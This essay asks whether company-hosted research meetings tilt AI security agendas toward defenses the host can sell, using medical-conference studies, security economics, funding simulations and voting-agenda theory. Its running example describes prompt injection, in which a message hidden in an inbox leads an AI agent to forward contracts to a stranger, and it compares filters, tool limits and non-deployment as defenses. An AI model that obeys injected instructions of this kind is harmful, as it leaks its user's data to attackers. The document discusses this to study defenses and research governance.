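# Do industry-hosted research meetings steer security agendas toward defenses that can be sold?

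## What a research convening is, and what steering by its host would look like

A research convening is a meeting, usually by invitation, at which people in a field discuss or rank the problems it should study next. It produces a research agenda, the set of questions that the field treats as most worth studying and funding. Health researchers do this often: Tong, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Reporting guideline for priority setting of health research (REPRISE)*, found 455 published studies that set research priorities by meeting, survey or both. Companies often host such meetings, pay for them or help to design them, and in AI security the meetings multiplied in 2025 and 2026. A company that hosts one may also sell some of the remedies under discussion. Nobody seems to have tested directly, for security, whether this pushes the agenda toward defenses that the company can sell, so the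 evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from medicine.

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as sending email or running code. They are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that it obeys the attacker. For example, an agent that sorts someone's inbox might obey a message telling it to forward last month's contracts to a stranger. Suppose a company that sells a filter against such messages hosts a two-day meeting on the security of AI agents, with forty researchers and a plan to publish ten priorities.

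### Six steps from subject to funding

The host first chooses the subject. Meetings on "securing AI agents" and "detecting prompt injection" would draw overlapping audiences, but the second would offer no obvious opportunity to ask whether an agent should read strangers' mail at all. Murphy, Black and colleagues (1998) describe the same choice in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, a review of 177 papers on how groups of clinicians reach agreement. An organizer can ask how to manage a condition or when to use a particular treatment, and the second question raises the problem of what to do about rival treatments. They graded this conclusion C, meaning it rested on experienced common sense rather than clear (A) or limited (B) research evidence, and listed the effect of a question's framing among the matters that still needed research.

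The second step, inviting guests, has much better evidence behind it. Murphy and colleagues gave an A to the finding that specialists favor the interventions they know best. Hutchings and Raine's *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (2006) covered 52 comparisons and found that practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. It found little general evidence that participants' other characteristics matter. If this carries over to security, a room full of people who build filters will rate filters highly, and the host can steer the meeting through the guest list alone. Organizers do plan their guest lists. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The Convening Playbook* (2026), a manual for organizers, advises them to define types of participant, then name a first choice and a substitute for each at least four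 months ahead. It also tells them to include people who disagree.

Third, somebody circulates a starting list of problems. Tong and colleagues note that some exercises take this list from the literature or existing data instead of asking participants. Whoever writes the list can also merge items, reword them and remove those "out of scope" before anyone votes. In *Research priorities for back pain*, patients and clinicians received a shortlist before their workshop, then sorted printed cards with a question on the front and its score from an earlier survey on the back. A question with no card starts at a disadvantage, and people can see the earlier scores before they rank anything.

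The fourth step is scoring or discussing the problems. The host picks the facilitator, the criteria, the number of rounds and the threshold for dropping an item. If one criterion is "usable within a year", a filter will score higher than a redesign of the whole agent, and the resulting numbers will look neutral. (Tong and colleagues mention the concern that scores give a false sense of objectivity.) Murphy and colleagues gave an A to two relevant findings. Repeated rating rounds make opinions converge, though it is unclear whether the group gets more accurate, and leaving out people with extreme views can markedly change the result. Organizers can design against such effects. In *What are the most important research questions within prediabetes?*, the organizers shuffled the question order for each respondent and sent the top five questions from each of four groups to the final workshop,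 so the largest group could not fill the shortlist by itself.

The fifth step is the report. The Rockefeller Foundation suggests having each small group record its "top 3 headlines" in a note template, and having one person clean up and summarize the notes afterwards. Much can be lost at this point. Murphy and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of opinion as well as its middle, since a median would hide that, say, a third of the forty researchers thought inbox agents should not exist yet. Published reports often give less detail than that. In a review of priority setting for childhood chronic disease that Tong and colleagues cite, only 50 of 84 studies described how they had collected and ranked topics.

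The sixth step is funding the work that follows, through grants, jobs, or access to data and systems. A host with money can fund the agenda items it prefers and leave out the rest. A host without money can still suggest ways to continue the work, and the Rockefeller Foundation advises offering guests three to five specific ones.

### Host, sponsor, co-designer, attendee

The host is the body that chooses the subject, the guests and the format, and it may differ from the body that pays. A sponsor gives money without formally running the meeting. A co-designer shares in some of the host's choices. An attendee can speak at the meeting in step four but has no say in the earlier steps.

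Labels on a conference program are a poor guide to these roles. *Co-Sponsorship Guidance* (Swindell, 2002), a memo for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), uses "co-sponsorship" for the joint development of an event and excludes bodies that offer only funds. A co-sponsor in this sense is a co-designer in the terms used here. Under HHS's purchasing rules (*311.7201 Funding and sponsorship*), paying for a conference does not automatically make the department its sponsor unless it paid for everything, and neither does sending staff. The label "sponsored by" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who picked the guests.

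Medical education has drawn the sharpest line between money and control. ACCME, the US body that accredits courses for practicing doctors, allows drug and device makers to fund courses under its *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020). The companies' owners and employees may not influence the planning, choice of teachers, delivery or evaluation, with narrow exceptions such as sessions limited to basic science. The organizer decides how to spend the money. These rules cover teaching rather than agenda-setting, and they cannot prevent an organizer who wants funding again next year from guessing what the company would like.

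The filter company in the example has a conflict of interest, which the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest here is finding the problems that matter most for security, and the secondary interest is revenue from the filter. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so pointing it out does not accuse anyone of misconduct. The chapter explains that policies do not try to examine motives because outsiders can rarely establish them and a serious attempt would be intrusive. It also holds that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other interests, only easier to measure. A professor whose reputation rests on redesigning agents also has a secondary interest at this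 meeting. Several theories might explain how a host could shift priorities while everyone involved stays honest.

### Which defenses a firm can sell

A sellable defense is one that a firm can charge for and withhold from those who do not pay, such as a filter, an audit or a monitoring service. Red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission, is sellable when a firm charges for it. An unsellable defense is one that no single firm can easily charge for, such as free standards, safer defaults, policing, legal liability or the decision not to deploy a system.

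Prompt injection has defenses of both kinds. The filter is the clearest product. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes detectors of this type as classifiers that identify malicious inputs before they reach the agent, and a vendor can charge for every message scanned. In the tests in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), cleaning every message that entered or left an agent cut the success rate of indirect injections from 43% to 9.5%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre holds in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that no product can fully remove the risk and that organizations have to manage it through careful design and operation.

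Limiting what an agent may do is a design choice. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, for example, the agent that retrieves documents can search them but cannot run code. Likewise, an inbox agent that can sort mail but not send it cannot forward the contracts, whatever it reads. *CapLite* (2026) lists more than a dozen recent defenses, several of which restrict an agent's privileges or check its tool calls before they run. Anyone can copy a published pattern like these, but a firm can also build it into a paid product, so whether it sells depends on the form it takes. Such limits also make agents less capable. The Record reported that the NCSC post pointed to one proposed fix whose own author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents."

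Another defense is not to deploy the agent. According to the NCSC post quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. That advice may save a company a great deal, but nobody can charge for it. Medicine has a close parallel in exercise as a treatment for depression, where *Randomised trials in context* relays the suggestion that trials are scarce because nobody can patent exercise.

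To code an agenda, take each item and work out what protection a solution would yield. Could a firm charge for that protection and withhold it from others? If not, the item is *not sellable*. If so, check whether the host offers such a product or service, or has announced one, at the time of the meeting. An item that passes is *sellable by the host*, and any other is *sellable by others*. With the filter company as host, and assuming that filters are all it sells, the codes come out like this:

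| Item on the agenda | Code |
|---|---|
| Better detection of injected instructions, for use in a filter | Sellable by the host |
| Red-teaming of agents as a paid service | Sellable by others |
| Limits on an agent's tools, as a commercial permissions product | Sellable by others |
| Limits on an agent's tools, as a free pattern or default setting | Not sellable |
| Criteria for when not to deploy an agent | Not sellable |

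Some agenda items will leave the form of the defense open. These count as not sellable, which makes any tilt toward products harder to detect. A university or government agency may sell nothing, so its agenda would score zero on "sellable by the host" whatever its content. A fair comparison codes both its agenda and a company-hosted agenda against that company's products.

The rule is fairly crude. It records who can charge for a defense directly and misses indirect gains. For example, a company that sells agents may profit from a free safety standard because buyers then trust agents more. The rule also doesn't measure merit, and better filters might well be the best thing for the field to work on over the next year.

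### Steering, and what only looks like it

Steering is a change the host causes in a field's priorities, compared with what another host would have produced. Suppose six of the filter company's ten published priorities concern filters. That alone is not evidence of steering, because a university that gathered the field in the same month might also have ended up with six. If the university would have ended up with three, the company's hosting added three filter items to the list. Nobody can hold the same meeting under two hosts, so every study of the question needs a stand-in for the meeting that did not happen.

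Even a real difference between two lists may be only a selection effect, which arises when hosts pick subjects and guests they already favor, without changing anyone's mind. If the filter company invites forty filter researchers who rank filters first and then return to the work they were already doing, its list will differ from the university's, but the field will not have changed direction. The field does change direction if a grant program or a crowd of new students then takes the list for the view of the whole field. Selection can therefore be the first step in steering, and a study that examines only the lists cannot tell whether the later steps happened.

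An experiment on clinicians shows one way to separate the views people bring to a meeting from the changes that happen there. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, had 346 general practitioners and mental health professionals, in 20 groups, rate 64 statements about four treatments on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants rated in private, saw how their group had voted (16 of the groups also met to discuss it), and rated in private again. In the first round, general practitioners rated cognitive behavioral therapy about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did. In the second, people moved toward their group's median by roughly 0.3 points for each point of distance from it. After adjusting for that pull, profession accounted for a further difference of only 0.12 points in how far people moved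 on cognitive behavioral therapy. Giving groups a literature review shifted the change by 0.16. Most of the disagreement therefore existed before the groups met.

No company hosted these groups, so the experiment concerns guests and documents and applies to hosts only by analogy. It does suggest that a host who wanted a particular result would have more influence through choosing whom to invite than through the discussion.

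### What could show a host's effect at each step

Each step leaves different traces, and a study that reads one kind of trace can say little about the others.

| Step | Evidence that could show the host's effect | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing the subject | Planning documents that record rejected subjects; similar meetings under different hosts | Whether hosts differ only because they specialize |
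| 2. Inviting guests | Full invitation lists set against a roster of the field; experiments that vary the mix of guests | Whether the same people would have come for another host |
| 3. Circulating a starting list | Dated drafts; experiments that give different lists to similar groups | Whether guests would have added what was missing |
| 4. Scoring or discussing | Private ratings before and after the discussion | Everything the host settled before the first rating |
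| 5. Writing the report | Notes or recordings set against the published text | Whether anyone acts on the report |
| 6. Funding what follows | Grants and papers before and after, on topics the meeting chose and on similar topics it passed over | Whether the meeting caused the shift or merely anticipated it |

Internal documents are the only entry that bears on intention. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The tobacco companies' aims are visible because lawsuits forced out their files. Without such files from technology companies, the paper does not claim that they mean to influence academia. Intention is also not strictly needed to show steering, which is defined by what the host causes, and a memo that proves a plan does not prove that the plan worked.

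Counts of published papers or funded projects are easier to get, but they reflect the combined result of all six steps and everything else that happened in the field that year. Participant lists name the people who came but omit those who declined and those who were never invited. In the clinicians' experiment, the organizers invited people from national random samples, and fewer than 7% of those invited to the face-to-face groups took part.

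## Theory: how a host could shift priorities without anyone being dishonest

The filter company could end up with a filter-heavy list even if everyone at its meeting gave an honest opinion. The reasons come from security economics, philosophers' simulations of scientific communities, and studies of committee voting. Most of this work concerns products, medical facts or legislation, so applying it to a research agenda is an extrapolation.

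### Who bears the loss

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as weak technology. His first example is cash machine fraud. In the US, a bank that rejected a customer's complaint had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while US banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Anderson concluded that problems are likely when the party who could protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails.

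Suppose an inbox agent forwards someone's contracts to a stranger. If the owner of the contracts bears the loss, the agent's maker and the filter company have a reason to ask which defense customers will pay for, but not much reason to ask which would prevent the most harm.

Protections that benefit everyone sell especially badly. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which attackers take over many ordinary computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer's owner might happily spend $100 on software that protects the machine, but probably wouldn't spend $1 to stop it being used to attack Amazon. Varian's remedy was to make the network operators pay for the damage, but that is a liability rule, which no company can sell.

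Free protections are also harder to fund. Suppose a safer default for agents would cost $1 million to develop and save each of 500 companies $10,000. The total savings would be $5 million, but no single company would spend $1 million to save $10,000, and the developer could not charge for the default because anyone could copy it. A filter that saves each company only $6,000 and sells for $4,000 would bring in $2 million. The market would therefore supply the filter, although the default would do more good. Similarly, a filter company can justify the cost of hosting a meeting about filters, but nobody has the same commercial reason to host one about the default. A government or a charity might host it instead.

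### Buyers who cannot judge, and sellers who cannot either

Anderson's other explanation uses the example of a used-car market. It has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars are left. If buyers can't tell a good filter from a bad one either, vendors gain little by making a better one.

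Independent testing could help, depending on who pays for it. Under an early US scheme, the Orange Book, the government tested products that it relied on. Later European and international schemes had the vendor pay, so vendors could shop for the most lenient tester. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases under the international scheme and found none of the outcomes satisfactory.

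Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, rejects the assumption that sellers know more than buyers. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but has no good way to check that it prevents burglaries. Hiring a burglar would test it against only that burglar, while others would look for the remaining gaps. In Grigg's notation, an attack costs C and happens with probability p. A product that cuts the cost by a fraction S and the probability by a fraction s has a benefit of Cp(S + s − sS). If a $1 million attack has a 10% chance of happening this year, a filter that halves the chance is worth $50,000. But neither buyer nor seller can find out s, partly because attackers adapt to the product.

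Grigg thinks buyers therefore choose on other grounds, mainly to avoid blame. After a breach, rivals and the press point at whatever the victim lacked. Companies protect themselves by all buying the same set of products, which they call best practices, and a product that has entered the set rarely leaves it. Grigg supports this argument with anecdotes rather than data. He later disagreed with Anderson in Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), which cites a survey commissioned by Microsoft and RSA, a security company. Nearly every firm surveyed rated its own controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. Grigg concedes that this doesn't settle who is right about sellers.

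In Anderson's version, some vendors know that their product is poor, so they have a motive to keep "test whether filters work" off the agenda, while a vendor with a good filter would want it on. In Grigg's version, the filter company sincerely believes in filters, and so do many of its guests, whose employers bought them for the same reasons as everyone else. Grigg's version fits an honest host better. It also implies that several companies could host separate meetings and get similar lists without coordinating.

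### Funding people who already agree

A company can also change a field by choosing whom to fund. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting any individual in it. Their main case involves a disagreement in the 1970s over how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the irregular beats went away, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth and Winkle.

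The companies also convened a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. According to Holman and Bruner, three talks dealt with measuring whether the drugs worked. One speaker said counting cardiac deaths was unreasonably expensive, another argued against using Lown's system for grading patients in research, and Morganroth spoke on how to analyze heartbeat data. Researchers with other views attended but didn't give talks. Morganroth had held his views before the companies funded him. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. By the time a large trial showed that the drugs raised the risk of death, they had killed an estimated tens of thousands of people or more.

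Since money might still have swayed the researchers unconsciously, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it can't. Twenty researchers choose between giving no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving the drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. Each round works as follows:

1. Each researcher runs trials of whichever option she thinks better. At the start, researchers run between 50 and 100 trials a round.
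2. Each has her own method, which makes an option look somewhat better or worse than it is. The spread of these errors is the community's diversity.
3. Each updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Who paid for the results plays no part.
4. The company funds anyone whose method flatters the drug by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points. A funded researcher runs extra trials, 20 or 100 in the reported runs.
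5. Occasionally someone leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher. The chance of copying a given researcher is her share of all the trials.

Company funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding strengthened this effect. When all researchers used the same method, the company could not select among them, so its money had no such effect. Diversity of methods also did some harm without a company, because some researchers then had methods that favored the wrong answer.

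One weakness of this model is that the simulated company knows every researcher's bias in advance. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removes that assumption. In its simulation of 100 scientists over 400 rounds, the company starts without knowing their biases and learns from the results of those it funds. The company still disrupted the consensus, and when the scientists were diverse enough, it often pulled them toward the wrong answer. To do this, it had to make some random funding choices, because a company that never did so committed too early to scientists who only looked friendly.

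These models describe belief about a fact, while an agenda ranks questions. The fifth step applies best to agendas. If we replace "method" with "topic", a student who joins a well-funded filter laboratory learns to build filters, and nobody has to believe anything false.

### Showing people a true but partial sample

The company doesn't have to fund any research if it can choose which honest results people see. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a model of this based on the tobacco industry, which sent a pamphlet of favorable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. In the model, an old treatment works half the time and a new one works slightly more often, for example 55% of the time. Scientists test the treatment they prefer and share their results. Policy makers run no tests, and on average they start out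 giving the new treatment a 25% chance of being better. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who forwards only the real studies in which the new treatment did badly.

Everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Each success of the new treatment multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. A policy maker who is 25% confident that the new treatment is better becomes 33% confident after a study with six successes in ten, or 18% confident after one with four.

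Suppose twenty scientists each run ten trials of the new treatment. By chance, about 26% of such studies will show fewer than five successes, so the propagandist has roughly five to forward each round. With average results, a policy maker who listens to two scientists sees her confidence in the truth fall from 25% to about 2% in one round. If she listens to all twenty, it rises to about 43%. In the simulations, policy makers also often became nearly certain of the falsehood while the scientists converged on the truth. Hearing from more scientists protected policy makers, and so did large studies, which leave fewer misleading results to forward.

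Weatherall and colleagues found that selective sharing was in many cases more effective than paying for studies and publishing only the favorable ones. A meeting's program and its report are both selections of this kind. A foundation officer who knows a field mainly through one company's report is like the policy maker who listens to two scientists. However, the model's propagandist misleads deliberately, while a host may simply like the talks it picks.

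Accurate research on one cause of a problem can draw attention away from another. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funded research on exercise and obesity. Exercise does matter, but someone who learns that inactivity explains much of the obesity around her may reasonably attribute less of it to soda. Similarly, many good papers on malicious messages could make an agent's broad permissions look like a smaller part of the problem.

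### What gets onto the ballot

The simplest form of agenda control is to leave an option off the list, so that no one can vote for it. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) was written by economists who belonged to a large flying club and had a chance to shape the agenda for its vote on which aircraft to own. The paper concludes that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. How wide that range is was not yet known.

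Take the forty researchers at the filter company's meeting, and invent their opinions. Sixteen rank filters first, then limits on agents' tools, then criteria for not deploying an agent. Thirteen put tool limits first, and of these, nine prefer filters to the deployment criteria and four the reverse. Eleven put the deployment criteria first and tool limits second. Everyone gets one vote and casts it honestly. Only the list changes:

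| Items on the list | Votes |
|---|---|
| Filters; tool limits; when not to deploy | Filters 16, tool limits 13, when not to deploy 11 |
| Filters; "restricting or withholding agents" | Restricting or withholding 24, filters 16 |
| Email filters; web filters; tool limits; when not to deploy | Tool limits 13, when not to deploy 11, email filters 9, web filters 7 |
| Filters; when not to deploy | Filters 25, when not to deploy 15 |

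Tool limits would beat filters 24 to 16 and the deployment criteria 29 to 11 in head-to-head votes. They still lose on the first list because opponents of filters split their votes, and they aren't on the last list.

Splitting an item hurts it here because each person has one vote, but it would help if people could tick every item they supported. If 25 of the forty would tick anything about filters, a host that split filters into four items would give filters four chances at the top ten, each with 25 votes. The voting rule therefore matters as much as the wording. Real agendas use formal scoring rules, including one for AI security that vendors helped design.

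If the eleven saw the problem coming, they could vote strategically for tool limits on the first list, and tool limits would win by 24 to 16. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a body of theory in which whoever sets the agenda has near-dictatorial power over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. The paper argues that this second result depends on considering only one type of agenda, and that the agenda setter's influence grows again with the wider variety that real committees use. Strategic voting can't help an item that isn't on the list, so guests would have to insist on adding it.

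A flying club has to fly whatever it votes to buy, whereas a research agenda binds nobody unless funders or students act on it.

### Growth without persuasion

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that half of a field works on sellable problems and that hosted funding makes that half grow 1.2 times as fast each year. If the other half grew by 10%, for example, the sellable half would grow by 32%. When p is the sellable share this year, next year's share is

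p' = 1.2p / (1.2p + 1 − p)

The share goes from 50% to about 55% in the first year, 71% after five years and 86% after ten. Nobody has changed their mind or switched topics. The result depends heavily on the 1.2, which is invented:

| Yearly growth advantage | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 56% | 62% |
| 1.1 | 62% | 72% |
| 1.2 | 71% | 86% |

Holman and Bruner's simulation builds in a similar advantage. When a researcher who runs 75 trials receives funding for 20 more, a given newcomer becomes about 1.27 times as likely to copy her method instead of an unfunded colleague's. Newcomers arrive slowly in the simulation, however, so shares would take far longer to change than in this example.

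If the extra funding stopped after five years and both halves then grew equally fast, the sellable share would stay at 71%, so a short burst of funding can have a lasting effect. But the unsellable half can lose share without doing less work. Suppose it stayed at 100 people for ten years while the sellable half grew to 619. Unsellable work would have shrunk only as a share of the field, unless the larger group also took over the journals, hiring committees and grant panels.

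### When the arguments imply no steering

A host that bears the losses from security failures has reason to want whatever works. A bank that plans to run agents itself, and must refund customers when they fail, should care about limiting the agents' tools and about when not to deploy them. The US banks in Anderson's example bore such losses, and they spent less on security and got better results. But this incentive covers only the host's own losses. The computer owners in Varian's example were willing to protect themselves but not Amazon.

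Rival hosts might also offset each other's influence. O'Connor and Freeborn note that while the sugar industry funded research on fat and heart disease, groups connected to fatty foods funded research on sugar and heart disease. Someone who read both bodies of research would have learned something about both foods. Likewise, a filter company, a seller of permissions software and a red-teaming firm would probably host meetings that favored different defenses. None of them sells advice against deploying an agent, so competition can balance one product against another and still leave the agenda tilted toward products. If Grigg is right about herding, competition may not even balance the products.

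Public money can close the growth gap. If grants sped up the unsellable half by the same factor of 1.2, the share would stay at 50%. With a factor of 1.1 the sellable share would still reach about 70% after ten years. The way funders choose matters too. Holman and Bruner added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, and it made things worse, because company money had already made its favorites productive. The agency helped when it ignored company-funded work in judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could identify that work, given how badly disclosure functions. In their own model, funding scientists at random worked against the company, although it only delayed the effect when diversity was high. (Real lotteries for grants usually screen proposals for quality first.)

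The best defense of company hosts is that they know the real threats. A vendor that scans messages for thousands of customers sees attacks that no university laboratory sees, and its priorities might differ from a university's because it is better informed. The host would still be steering the agenda, but the field would be better off. Grigg's argument weakens this defense but doesn't refute it, because a company may know which attacks arrive and still not know what stops them. The company also sees mostly attacks on paying customers, and commercial reporting neglects threats to civil society.

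Over many meetings, a host's better information about threats should affect the agenda differently than a commercial tilt would. There is no obvious reason why the worst attacks would always be the ones the host's product stops, so a company that ranks threats using better information should sometimes give top priority to a defense it cannot sell.

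## Comparisons of drug-company meetings with other medical meetings

Courses for doctors offer the closest thing to a controlled test of how a meeting's backer affects it, because drug companies pay for many of them while others take no company money. Licensing boards in the United States require doctors to keep taking these courses, known as continuing medical education or CME. By 2003 about half the money for accredited courses came from commercial sources, according to the National Academies' *Conflicts of Interest in Medical Education*. Comparisons of the two kinds of course apply only in part to industry-hosted research meetings, because in most of them a university hosts the course and the company sponsors it, and because the courses teach doctors which treatments to use, while a research meeting decides what to study.

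### Rival sponsors, the same drugs

In the 1980s Georgetown University ran two courses on calcium channel blockers, which treat high blood pressure, and a different manufacturer paid for each. Bowman (1986), in *The Impact of Drug Company Funding*, counted how often the speakers mentioned each drug. The sponsor's drug got 31% of the mentions in one course and 60% in the other. In both courses, speakers were more likely to describe good effects when discussing the sponsor's drug than when discussing its rivals. The few direct comparisons also usually favored the sponsor's drug. The university had guidelines that were supposed to prevent this.

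The two courses covered the same subject under different sponsors, as a test of steering requires. But two courses are a small sample, and the 31% is close to the third that each drug would have received in an even split, since three drugs of this class were competing at the time. The evidence from that course is therefore in the tone of the remarks. The counts also can't separate steering from selection, because a company might pay for a course whose likely speakers already prefer its drug.

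In *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding*, Bowman and Pearle (1988) surveyed 374 physicians who attended three courses, the two on calcium channel blockers and one on beta blockers (another type of blood pressure drug). The doctors reported their own prescribing just before the course and again six months later. Overall, reported prescribing of the sponsors' products rose.

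Carlat Psychiatry Blog's *Using CME to Build Market Share* (2008), a post by a critic of industry-funded courses, gives the detailed figures. Pfizer's drug Procardia had 47.9% of new prescriptions in its class before a course Pfizer funded and 53.5% six months afterwards. When the maker of Cardizem, a rival drug, funded a course, Cardizem's share rose from 31.4% to 50.1% and Procardia's fell to 29.3%. A market-wide trend wouldn't explain why Procardia gained after its own maker's course and lost after its rival's, unless the courses took place at quite different times. Metoprolol, the sponsor's drug in the beta blocker course, gained more than any other drug discussed there.

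The replies were patchy, however. For one of the calcium channel blocker courses, 73% of the doctors replied before it and 54% afterwards, and Bowman and Pearle could not match the two sets of replies. Some of the change might only reflect who bothered to answer the second time. We can check how much. Assume that everyone who replied the second time had also replied the first time, and that all the doctors wrote equally many prescriptions:

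- Procardia's rise from 47.9% to 53.5% could then happen without any doctor changing habits. The doctors who dropped out would only need to have used Procardia for about 32% of their prescriptions.
- Cardizem's rise is too big for this. Even if the dropouts had never prescribed Cardizem, its share among the remaining doctors would have been about 42%, which is well short of 50.1%.

The Procardia result could be due to which doctors happened to reply, but the Cardizem result probably isn't. Nobody checked the doctors' reports against pharmacy records, and other events or advertising could have influenced the doctors in the meantime.

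Bowman and Pearle suggested five explanations. The speakers may have favored the sponsor's drug. Sales representatives may have talked to the doctors at the course, or called on them afterwards. The course may have been one part of a larger advertising campaign. Or the doctors may have liked the course and felt goodwill toward the company that paid for it. Only the first explanation concerns what the speakers said. This suggests that a company may gain from the contacts it makes at a research meeting even if the program is balanced.

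### Symposia with a free vacation

Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, avoided the problem of self-reports by using a hospital pharmacy's inventory records. Drug companies had offered doctors all-expenses-paid trips to popular vacation spots to attend symposia the companies sponsored. The study tracked two drugs that doctors could use only on hospitalized patients, for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after. Average use rose from 81 units to 272 for drug A and from 34 to 87 for drug B. Large hospitals across the country didn't show the same pattern over that period, so a general rise in the drugs' popularity is an unlikely explanation.

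The researchers also interviewed ten of the doctors invited to each symposium. Most of those who went believed that such a trip would not change their prescribing. Since the records cover total use, a few doctors could have produced the whole increase, and the others could have been right that their own prescribing would not change. But at least some doctors who went, or colleagues they talked to, changed what they used.

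This is good evidence that the package worked, but it does little to show which part was responsible. Doctors got a vacation, talks and probably some time with company staff. A fair test of the sponsor's effect on the talks would have sent another group of doctors to the same resort to hear an independent program, and nobody did that.

The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* raises a different objection to this type of research, which is that the doctors who meet with drug companies are not a random sample. They may already want to change what they prescribe, in which case a change afterwards is neither surprising nor worrying. Companies could also have invited doctors whose hospitals were about to adopt the drugs anyway.

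Later research has added little. A 2017 systematic review, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, found only two studies of how company-funded courses affect prescribing. One was Orlowski and Wateska's, then 25 years old. The other found that doctors who never attended sponsored events prescribed generics more often than doctors who did (83% against 76%) and spent less per patient on branded drugs whose patents had expired (£27 against £44). The reviewers judged this study to have a high risk of bias, and doctors who avoid sponsored events surely differ from their colleagues in other ways.

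Newer work mostly relies on the payment records that US companies must now publish. The University of Toronto's *Pharma companies sponsored over a million events for U.S. health professionals* describes a count of company-sponsored events in a single year, based on those records. The count excludes conferences, so it is more informative about dinners with a sales pitch than about the meetings at issue here. No one seems to have repeated the 1980s design, with rival sponsors and one subject, on a larger scale.

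### What the symposia left in print

Medical journals often publish a symposium's papers together, and these are easier to study than the talks. Lisa Bero, who studies industry's influence on health research, used such papers in three projects.

In *The Publication of Sponsored Symposiums in Medical Journals*, Bero, Galbraith and Rennie (1992) identified 625 published symposiums. Of these, 42% had a single drug company as sponsor. Those symposiums were more likely than others to have misleading titles and to call drugs by their brand names, and less likely to have been peer reviewed. Angel (1993), in a letter titled *Publication of Sponsored Symposiums in Medical Journals*, objected on behalf of the Coalition of Healthcare Communicators that the measures were arbitrary and that the research seemed to assume industry involvement must be bad. He had a point about titles, since whether a title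 misleads is a judgment, but anyone can count brand names and check whether a paper was peer reviewed.

Cho and Bero (1996), in *The Quality of Drug Studies Published in Symposium Proceedings*, drew a random sample from the same set of symposiums and matched the papers with articles from the journals that had published them. Among papers that acknowledged drug-company support, 39 of 40 (98%) favored the drug under study, compared with 89 of 112 (79%) among papers without such support.

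This comparison divides papers by who paid, not by whether they came from a meeting, so it is more evidence about sponsors than about meetings. The difference could also arise without bias if companies spend their money on drugs that have already done well. Even among papers without company support, four in five were favorable.

The third project concerned second-hand smoke. Bero and colleagues (1994), in *Sponsored Symposia on Environmental Tobacco-Smoke*, compared articles from symposia with ordinary journal articles on the same subject:

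| | Symposium articles | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the industry that the smoke is not harmful | 46% | 20% |
| Had authors with ties to the tobacco industry | 35% | 6% |
| Examined the effects on health | 22% | 49% |

The first two rows allow a rough test of whether the choice of guests explains the difference in opinion. Suppose that authors with industry ties always took the industry's side. In the journals, they would account for 6 of the 20 percentage points of agreement. The other 14 would come from the remaining 94% of articles, so about 15% of unaffiliated authors would have agreed with the industry. If unaffiliated authors at the symposia agreed at the same rate, total agreement there would be 35% plus 15% of the remaining 65%, or about 45%, close to the actual 46%. The choice of guests could therefore explain nearly the whole gap, though it would explain less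 if affiliated authors did not always side with the industry.

The third row matters most for research agendas because it concerns which questions people asked. Fewer than a quarter of the symposium articles on second-hand smoke examined whether it makes people ill. As with Coca-Cola's research on exercise, an accurate article on a topic such as office ventilation could still draw attention away from that question. Tobacco companies are an unusual case, however, because they had a product to protect from regulation and their lawyers secretly controlled the program and guest list of many symposia.

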